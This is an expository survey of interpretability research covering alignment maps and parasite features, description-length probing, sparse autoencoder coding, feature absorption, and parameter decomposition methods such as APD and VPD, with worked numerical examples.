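The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. The task, *indirect object identification*, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm's only variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the four models tested (31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) learned the task. Reversible networks nonetheless aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with all four models at random initialisation.

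The maps needed for close alignment became simpler as the network learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers gave near-perfect alignment at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached this only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close only for the fully trained model. We can therefore infer quite a lot about what the network has learned from the map complexity needed to reach a given accuracy, but almost nothing from accuracy under the most flexible map. Sutter and colleagues admit that the orthogonal results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify the inference formally. Even orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they had learned part of the task too.

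### Does the map work on new inputs?

One reply to the theorem is to test maps on unfamiliar inputs, where a table of memorised answers is useless. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used training and test sets with no names in common, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, reversible networks still aligned perfectly and orthogonal maps did reasonably well. This is strong evidence that the alignments with the untrained model depended on particular names, although it comes from one model size and one task.

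Geiger and colleagues reply by appealing to generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every sufficiently large network implements every algorithm for its task, since the map gives a researcher real control over the network's outputs, but they deny that every implementation explains something. People want explanations that predict behaviour in cases they haven't examined. A child who uses the algorithm above to tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation should also be able to do so when arrows replace the faces. A map tailored to the faces gives no reason to expect such generalisation. They also cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

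One argument for penalizing complexity in the map concerns representation. For part of a network to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and the part must be able to represent the thing incorrectly. Suppose a network misjudges one pair of lists. One could say that it represents the pair incorrectly, or one could propose a slightly different algorithm that gives the same answer by design. The modified algorithm fits the network better, but under it the answer no longer counts as a mistake. To call the answer a mistake, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well, and that preference already penalizes complexity.

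### What the debate about probes left behind

Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about probes several years earlier. A powerful probe might learn to compute a property, such as a word's part of speech, instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues say their dilemma revives that debate, which they consider unsettled. Three of the proposals from that debate directly concern the cost of a map.

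Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label and trained probes to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. A trustworthy probe should predict the real labels well and the random ones badly. Researchers have since applied the same control to alignment maps.

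In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) recorded the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity and compared the resulting curves, rather than picking a single probe. This shows the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity but doesn't determine which point on the curve to prefer.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured accuracy and effort together in bits. For example, a sender and a receiver might both have the network's activations for 1,000 words, while only the sender has the words' binary labels. Sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. In the *online code*, the sender transmits the first batch of labels in full, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe then predicts the next batch, and each label takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, where *p* is the probability the probe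 gave that label. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process with the next batch.

Suppose a probe guesses at one bit per label while it learns the property from the first 100 labels, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The remaining 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe instead guesses until it has seen 600 labels, the total is about 661 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second has a longer code because the property was harder to extract. An alternative, the *variational code*, directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

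Voita and Titov found that probes could reach similar accuracy on real grammatical labels and on random ones, but the random labels needed much longer codes. They could therefore use code length to detect memorisation without first limiting the probe's size.

### Whose effort does code length measure?

The online code could also work for alignment maps, with the algorithm's answers after each swap as the labels. A map that had to learn every name separately would keep needing extra bits for new names, while one that had learned a general rule would soon need very few. Code length measured this way favors maps that generalize, as does the test with unfamiliar names.

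However, code length measures interpretation complexity only for a small classifier with a particular architecture and training procedure, and no knowledge of the subject. A linear probe cannot decode an onion representation at all, although a person can learn the rule from one sentence. The labels are also supplied in advance, so code length measures how hard it is to connect activations to a concept such as "noun", but not how hard it is to explain the concept to somebody who lacks it. A dictionary entry for "35 to 55 characters into the line" might have a very short code and still mean little to most people.

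A linear probe may be a better model of the network's later layers, which start by taking weighted sums. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers often treat linear decodability as a sign that information is easy for a downstream system to use. This is a reason to care about the probe's code length, but it concerns faithfulness more than human understanding.

Kolmogorov complexity would be a worse way to penalize complex maps. For any finite set of inputs, a fairly short program can carry out the construction in the theorem's proof. Given an activation, the program tries inputs until one produces that activation. After a swap, it runs the algorithm to get the required answer, then searches for an unused activation that leads to that answer. Apart from the network, which the reader already has, the program needs little more than the algorithm and a few search instructions. The map that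 makes the test trivial therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it might take longer than the age of the universe to run. A useful test must also penalize computing time or restrict which kinds of map are allowed.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the construction in the theorem, but it misses any variable that a network stores nonlinearly and still allows some false alignments.

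Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers, and one of its layers contains two unrelated coordinates. The coordinate c is 1 if the units digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but later layers ignore it. The coordinate s is normally 0. Setting s below −1 lowers the model's answer by ten, and setting it above 1 raises the answer by ten. A linear map can keep c and replace s with w = s − c.

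The sum 27 + 64 has a carry, so c = 1 and w = −1, while 18 + 11 has no carry, so c = −1. Copying c from the second sum into the first while leaving w unchanged gives s = w + c = −2, and the answer drops from 91 to 81, as we would expect if c were the model's carry variable. Swaps in the other direction raise the answer by ten, and swaps between two sums that both have a carry change nothing. The test gives a perfect score even though the link between c and s exists only in the map.

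In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call a false variable of this kind a *parasite feature*. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates appeared to find one. Deleting those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is not conclusive. The same kind of map also made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia-1B chose a singular or plural verb, although the choice does not depend on gender in English.

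Penalizing the length of the map's description would do little to prevent this. A researcher who swaps one coordinate of a rotated activation reads and changes the variable along the same direction, while a parasite feature needs one direction for reading and another for writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the additional direction takes 32,768 bits at 8 bits per number, which only doubles the length. A genuine variable might also need two directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which makes it harder for a map to work by amplifying small differences. Deleting the supposed variable, as in the addition experiment, tests whether the network needs it, which neither restriction does.

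### Setting the exchange rate

The other option is to allow nonlinear maps and penalize their complexity, but this requires deciding how much accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they see no principled way to make that decision. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise a trade-off chosen case by case.

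Description length measures both a map's complexity and its errors in bits, but the trade-off between them depends on how many swaps the description covers, and nothing about the network determines that number. Suppose a linear map correctly predicts the yes-or-no answer for 90% of swaps, and a nonlinear map predicts all of them but takes 50,000 more bits to write down. Correcting the linear map's mistakes takes about 0.469 bits per swap, so the nonlinear map gives a shorter total description only if it covers more than about 107,000 swaps. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the test set had 10,000 swaps and the training set had 1.28 million, so the linear map would give the shorter total on the test set and the nonlinear map would on the training set.

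Gauderis and colleagues avoid setting a rate by fixing a tolerance for error in advance. In this example, a researcher who tolerates errors on 10% of swaps would choose the linear map, but one who tolerates 9% would have to choose the nonlinear one.

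## Shorter codes in sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde and colleagues also fix a tolerance for error in advance. In their scheme, a sender transmits the SAE's dictionary once, then lists the active entries and their strengths for each token of text. Work from 2023 had already found that an entropy measure dips when a dictionary has the right number of entries for an artificial dataset. Ayonrinde and colleagues' paper was the first to treat the whole SAE as a code and choose between SAEs by code length.

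Until then, most researchers had compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given *L0*, the average number of dictionary entries active at once. A lower L0 leaves a reader fewer entries to look up for each token. But a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation the network can produce would explain nothing, even though it would score best on both measures, with an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction.

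### Counting bits in GPT-2

For each token, the length of the code is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where D is the number of entries in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. The term log₂ D pays for saying which entry is active. With 7 bits per strength, three codes for GPT-2's activations compare as follows.

| Code | L0 | D | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
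| Raw activations | 768 | – | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

The raw activations need no log₂ D term because the sender transmits all 768 numbers in a fixed order. The last dictionary covers every possible 128-token text from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, because an activation depends on the preceding text as well as the current token.

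The paper gives 13,993 bits for that last code, but this is the result of multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding them, as the formula requires. Ayonrinde and colleagues explained this to a reader who could not reproduce the figure. After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the last code is 1.4 times as long rather than ten times. The comparison also favours the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

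None of these figures includes the SAE's dictionary, which has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens. Leaving out the dictionary is therefore reasonable for a large dataset.

Because of the omission, a larger dictionary lengthens the code very little. Doubling D adds only one bit per active entry. An SAE with 50,000 entries would have a shorter code than the one in the table once its L0 fell from 65 to 62. It would save about 3 bits per token, but the reader would have twice as many entries to label.

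### Dots, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different widths and values of L0 until all had the same reconstruction error. They rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, which barely changed that error, and then computed the length of each SAE's code.

| SAE | What the entries look like | Length of the code |
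|---|---|---|
| Narrow, high L0 | Dots and small fragments | Long, because each image needs many strengths |
| Intermediate | Pen strokes that several digits share | Shortest |
| Wide, low L0 | Nearly whole digits | Long, because choosing from a huge dictionary takes many bits |

This is a clear example of representation complexity and interpretation complexity both decreasing. Anyone who can write already thinks of digits as made of strokes, so the entries of the shortest code need little explanation. Minimising L0 alone would have led to the wide SAE, which mostly memorises examples.

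The result comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged the entries by eye. They acknowledge that a different dataset or tolerance could make an extreme solution the shortest.

### Why short codes need a second condition

A short code is not enough to explain GPT-2's activations. A sender could transmit the text and let the receiver run GPT-2 on it, which would recover the activations exactly. This would take only log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits per token, about a ninetieth of the length of the SAE's code, but the decoder would be the same network that the researcher wanted to explain.

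Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude decoders like this with a condition they call *independent additivity*. If z₁, z₂, … are the contributions of the active entries and e(z) is the explanation of z, the condition is

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The condition is that a reader can understand each entry separately and then combine the explanations. The paper's example is the phrase "big blue bouncy ball", in which each word adds its own information. Without this condition, a reader might have to study how entries interact, and 25,000 entries form about 312 million pairs.

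An ordinary SAE meets the condition because its decoder is linear, so each entry adds the same direction whatever else is active. A general nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one entry could then depend on all the others. The onion representation is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The upper bound of Gauderis and colleagues lacks a rule for building the explanation of the whole from the explanations of the parts. Independent additivity also supplies one that is the same for every SAE, which is to list the parts.

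The additivity condition has two limits. First, explanations in ordinary language do not always combine additively; "toy gun", for example, does not mean something that is both a toy and a gun. Second, a linear decoder guarantees additivity only for the activations it reconstructs. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to those activations, so two entries in the code can still interact in their effect on the network's output.

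The later paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the number of bits as a measure of "conciseness", one of several virtues an explanation can have. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use entropy to measure the network instead of the explanation. They calculate how evenly the total activation is spread over an SAE's entries and convert the result into a number of "effective features". On simple tasks with capacity to spare, networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool them, had more effective features. One might have expected fewer, because earlier studies had found that such networks learn more interpretable features.

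### Two concepts or three?

Independent additivity lets the sender encode each entry separately and add up the lengths. For an entry that is simply on or off, and on with probability p, the average length is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this to study *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. Some splitting is useful. In one study they cite, a small dictionary had a single entry for mathematical terminology, while larger ones had separate entries for quantifiers and category theory. The same study found dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts, and this splitting was not useful.

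Suppose a network represents two properties, "red" and "triangle", each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can give each property its own entry and activate both for a red triangle. Or it can use three entries that are never active together: one for red things that aren't triangles, one for triangles that aren't red, and one for red triangles. The two versions reconstruct the activations equally well.

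| Entries | L0, independent | Bits, independent | L0, together in 5% | Bits, together in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "triangle" | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Three exclusive entries | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.15 | 0.859 |

L0 is lower with three entries in both cases, so sparsity always favors the split. Description length improves on sparsity because it favors the split only if the properties occur together often enough, which here means in more than about 2.5% of inputs. If the properties are independent, they occur together in only 1% of inputs, and the two-entry code is shorter.

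When the properties coincide in 5% of inputs, though, the shorter code is harder to read. It has three entries to label instead of two, and "red" no longer has its own entry, so a reader has to check two entries to see whether the network has detected the colour. Even if the glossary were counted, the three-entry code would eventually be shorter overall. It saves 0.079 bits per input, so it would make up for 100 extra bits of glossary after about 1,270 inputs.

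The saving arises because each entry must be encoded separately. If the sender first transmits whether the input is red, then uses a code for "triangle" that depends on the answer, the two original entries take only 0.848 bits. This is shorter than the three-entry code and keeps both concepts. The decoder is still linear and each entry keeps its label, since only the method of transmission has changed.

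### Birds and other animals

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code of this kind for concepts that form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so the sender can first say whether an animal is present and, only if one is, say whether a bird is present. The average code length is then H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of "animal" and "bird". The table compares the options if animals appear in 25% of inputs and birds in 5%.

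| Entries | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The last code is the shortest, and it preserves the relationship between the concepts as people understand it. Minimising L0 would never select it, because the second code has a lower L0, and minimising description length selects it only if the researcher has built the hierarchy into the code. An ordinary SAE, whose entries are all on the same level, allows only the codes in the first two rows, and the second of these has both the lower L0 and the shorter description length.

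### Feature absorption

Ordinary SAEs do learn the second kind of code. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on four artificial features, one active in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features appear only with the common one, just as the feature "bird" would appear only with "animal". The SAE's entry for the common feature switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's entry came to include both features' directions. The researchers call this *feature absorption*.

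The researchers found the same thing in language models. A public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has an entry that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such words but not on "short", which has its own entry. The "short" entry's direction lines up with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as the first entry's does, but the "short" entry activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell the word. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the entry's direction, switching it off made little difference.

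Absorption makes labels misleading. An accurate label for the first entry would be "starts with S, except for short", followed by any other exceptions. Naming each exception takes about 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 words, but finding the exceptions is harder, because the entry's strongest activations give no sign of them. Someone who relied on such an entry to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, would miss cases without knowing it.

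Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main entry is completely inactive and a single other entry clearly takes its place.

### Nested dictionaries

One remedy is to change the training objective so that general entries have to stay general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In the main experiment, the smallest has 2,048 entries and the largest 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own entries. If the "starts with S" entry in a small dictionary did not activate on "short", that dictionary's reconstruction would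 be less accurate, because the specialised entry for "short" is available only in a larger one.

They compared this design with a standard SAE of the same size on Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 40.

| | Standard SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

With the same L0 and dictionary size, the bound gives both SAEs the same code length, but the nested SAE has a larger error. To match the standard SAE's error, it would need more active entries and so a longer code. The nested SAE thus compresses slightly less well, but its entries are much easier to label correctly. A code that used the hierarchy might recover some of the lost compression.

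Nested training takes about 50% longer with five dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful entries will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

### When L0 is too low

Absorption requires a hierarchy, but a low L0 can corrupt a dictionary even without one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features, but with an L0 of 5, every dictionary entry was a mixture of features that tend to occur together.

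The SAE learned mixtures because they reduced its error, not because training failed. With an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features that was also limited to five active entries. When only five entries can be used to represent the eleven features present, the error is lower if each entry also partly represents the features that usually occur with its main one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

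When two features rarely occur together, each one's entry also includes a negative amount of the other. An entry for French poetry might include a small negative amount of Harry Potter, which makes statistical sense but would puzzle anyone trying to label the entry.

Description length solves this problem only if the tolerance is strict. At 7 bits per strength, each active entry from a dictionary of 50 takes 12.6 bits, so the mixed dictionary's five active entries take about 63 bits. If the tolerance is 2.73, the true features need more than five active entries, so their code is longer and the shortest code uses the wrong features. If the tolerance is close to zero, the mixed dictionary can't meet it, and the true features can give the shortest code, at about 139 bits. A researcher studying a real network doesn't know which tolerance separates the two cases.

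Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object, on practical grounds, to choosing L0 by description length, because the method compares SAEs with nearly equal errors and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. They suggest measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since mixed entries share components. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of entries detected known concepts best near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Overlap is more useful for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

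### Do better codes score better?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, looked for a general relationship between compression and usefulness. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models and scored them on eight measures. These included the traditional trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, absorption, the detection of known concepts, and the ability to change one fact about a city without disturbing others. The team also explored a measure based on description length but did not include it in the eight.

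SAEs that did better on the traditional trade-off did not reliably do better on other measures. Nested SAEs were middling on the trade-off at low L0, but scored best on five of the eight measures at L0 between 40 and 200. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but made absorption worse, except in nested SAEs, where it hardly changed. No single L0 was best on every measure, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, somewhat below the roughly 200 suggested by the overlap measure.

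Lower L0 and larger dictionaries often raised the score on the measure closest to readability. To calculate this score, a language model describes an entry from examples, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the entry. But the test texts are ones that activate the entry plus some random ones, and few random texts will contain an exception such as "short". An entry can therefore score well even if it fails to activate on some texts that fit its description.

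Two papers raise broader doubts about this score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the score cannot separate a trained transformer from one with random weights. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the score mixes how interpretable an entry is with how well the language model described it.

Some of the other measures have also proved unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests, including one added later. Two tests that measure how cleanly an SAE isolates a concept by deleting entries failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data, one of them ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Both tests are among the five measures on which nested SAEs had done best, so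 the remaining evidence for nested SAEs is their results on absorption, concept detection and editing facts.

Chanin also trained four closely related versions of the nested SAE, three times each, to see which measures could distinguish them. Only seven of 34 measures did so reliably, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers keep optimising compression, which they can measure precisely, even though it is a poor guide to the qualities they care about.

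### Scoring against known features

Artificial data avoid the problem of unreliable scores because researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies. Every feature was a direction, so the linear representation hypothesis held by design. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 entries each.

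Nested SAEs recovered the true features best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. *Matching pursuit* SAEs did the reverse. These SAEs select their active entries one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation before selecting the next. The extra flexibility let them use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without improving the dictionary.

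This is the most direct evidence that a shorter code can have worse features. All the SAEs had the same number of entries, so the one that reconstructs best at a given L0 also needs the fewest active entries to reach a given error. Choosing by description length would therefore favour matching pursuit SAEs over nested ones. Requiring independent additivity would not prevent this, because matching pursuit SAEs also have linear decoders. But none of the five types recovered the features perfectly, and real networks may have features that are not single directions.

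### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) allows for such features by changing the unit of the dictionary from a single direction to a block of directions that switch on and off together. The 2024 paper about SAEs as codes, which Pearce and Sharkey also worked on, had mentioned grouped directions as a natural extension. Grouping keeps independent additivity because a reader can still understand each block separately.

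Blocks save bits because the sender names a group of directions once instead of naming each direction. Suppose a feature occupies three dimensions. In a dictionary of 25,000 separate directions, each active entry takes 14.6 bits to name and 7 bits for its strength, so three entries take 3 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 65 bits. If the same directions form 8,333 blocks of three, one block takes 13 bits to name and 24 bits for its three strengths, which now need a sign bit each, or 37 bits in total.

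Fel and colleagues compared description lengths on DINOv3, a vision model. All three versions of their method gave shorter codes than SAEs, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. Reconstruction alone could not determine the block size, because it favours larger blocks. On artificial data made of circles, spheres and other shapes, individual blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of the shapes they matched, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE, which broke the shapes into pieces.

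The glossary may shrink as well. An SAE had one direction for a rabbit's face, while a block covered the face and used different regions for the nose and eyes. A reader can label the whole block "rabbit's face" and then describe its regions, instead of working out which of thousands of separate entries belong together, as with the features that tile a curve. But describing the regions also takes bits, which the comparison of code lengths leaves out.

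## Shorter descriptions of weights, circuits and proofs

A block dictionary, like an SAE, describes a network's activations but not the weights that produce them. Researchers have therefore also looked for short descriptions of the weights, of the circuits that carry out particular tasks, and of proofs about what a network does.

### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, or APD. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that its parts are polysemantic. To find better parts, they treat all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and write it as a sum of lists of the same length:

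θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The method assumes that a network doesn't need everything it has learned for every input. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across many neurons and several layers. If one component holds all those weights, removing it should not change how the network completes a sentence about football.

Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements:

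1. **They add up to the original weights.**
2. **Each input needs only a few of them.** APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the top few and runs the network on their sum. The output should match the original.
3. **Each one is simple.** It should involve few layers, and its matrices should have low *rank*. A matrix of rank one computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and writes the result along a single direction.

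The network that stored five features as a pentagon has a weight matrix with two rows and five columns, with a column for each feature. This matrix is the sum of five components, each containing one of its columns and zeros elsewhere. An input with one active feature needs only one component. Braun and colleagues recovered components of this kind from a toy model of superposition. They also separated the functions in a network that computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, including functions that spanned several layers.

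APD is impractical for larger networks because each component contains as many numbers as the whole network has weights. Its successor, *stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), uses subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a subcomponent can be described with 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix has 589,824. SPD also trains a network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, and tests these predictions by randomly weakening or removing the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant.

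### Testing components against an adversary

Random tests can miss combinations that would break the network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the worst combination. They call the result *adversarial parameter decomposition* and abbreviate it to VPD, because they had already used the other acronym. The method works as follows:

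1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, which training keeps small.
2. For each token, predict an importance between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Choose some of these multipliers at random, and others by searching for the combination that damages the output most.
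5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output changes as little as possible, while keeping the importances low.

Suppose one subcomponent raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that removes all the parts it considers unimportant together could mislabel both as unimportant. The adversary would remove only one, which changes the output by 5 and reveals the error.

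The search also excludes lookup tables, which have a separate component for every training input, built to produce the right output for that input alone. Each input would need only one component, but the components would reveal nothing about how the network works. Lookup tables fail the adversarial test because switching on components built for other inputs ruins the output.

A subcomponent limited to rank one can still have more than one function. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical network with 64 small circuits, in groups of eight that share neurons. The circuits in each group add up to a rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents, one per group, can replace all 64. This makes the list an eighth as long, but each subcomponent then needs eight labels.

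To discourage such mergers, VPD adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. For a subcomponent that is fully important on N tokens, the penalty is proportional to

N × log₂(1 + N).

A subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,967 units, while two needed on 500 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 8,969. A simple count of uses would give 1,000 in both cases. Despite the lower penalty for separate subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its input was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative.

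### VPD on a small language model

The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. VPD used only 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and needed 205 per token on average.

Describing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in the model's other matrices. The 205 subcomponents used on one token therefore take roughly 315,000 to 787,000 numbers, or 1% to 3% of the weights. But all 9,972 take roughly 15 million to 38 million, so the full list may be longer than the weights it replaces. VPD shortens the description of what the model uses on each token, but representation complexity counts every distinct component, so a VPD decomposition is not necessarily a compressive refinement.

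Keeping only the important subcomponents also makes the model's predictions worse. The last column below shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
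| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A person would most like to read the version in the last row, but it predicts only as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The figure for the SAE in GPT-4 is similar, at 10%, although that SAE replaced a single layer of a much larger model.

The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (0 when two sets of predictions are identical), was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny effects from circuits that normally hardly matter, and a description that had to include all those circuits would be much longer.

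The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by using them to replace the same parts of the model. With standard training, VPD had a lower loss than the transcoders at a given level of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or total active parameters. But standard transcoders learn to reproduce activations layer by layer, while VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output. When the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it still performed better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

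No method clearly won on interpretability scores either. The researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't belong. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. That cutoff seems reasonable, since it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. However, the test shows only that the texts have something in common, not that a person could explain what the subcomponent does with them.

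VPD's clearest advantage is that it avoids feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the original (the definition of "in use" is slightly different here), so a larger VPD dictionary doesn't increase the number of components to describe. Transcoders used nearly all the entries in their dictionaries, whether those had 4,000 entries or 32,000.

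Some subcomponents also simplify the glossary because they span multiple attention heads. In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other subcomponents had little effect. The label "look at recent tokens" can therefore replace several partial descriptions of individual heads.

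### A description of what?

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the parameters used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. The computation also includes the network's nonlinear functions, which determine how the effects of different parameters combine.

Suppose two subcomponents send 3 and −2 to the same ReLU neuron. Alone, the first makes the neuron output 3 and the second makes it output 0, but together they make it output 1. Both subcomponents have very short descriptions, but a reader who knows only their separate effects would predict the wrong total. Independent additivity does not resolve the same difficulty for SAEs.

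The researchers' circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input, but they don't solve this problem because nobody could use them to calculate the output without the original model. An early analysis suggests that the interactions between subcomponents are simpler than in the worst case. The team has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is and describes finding one as an open problem.

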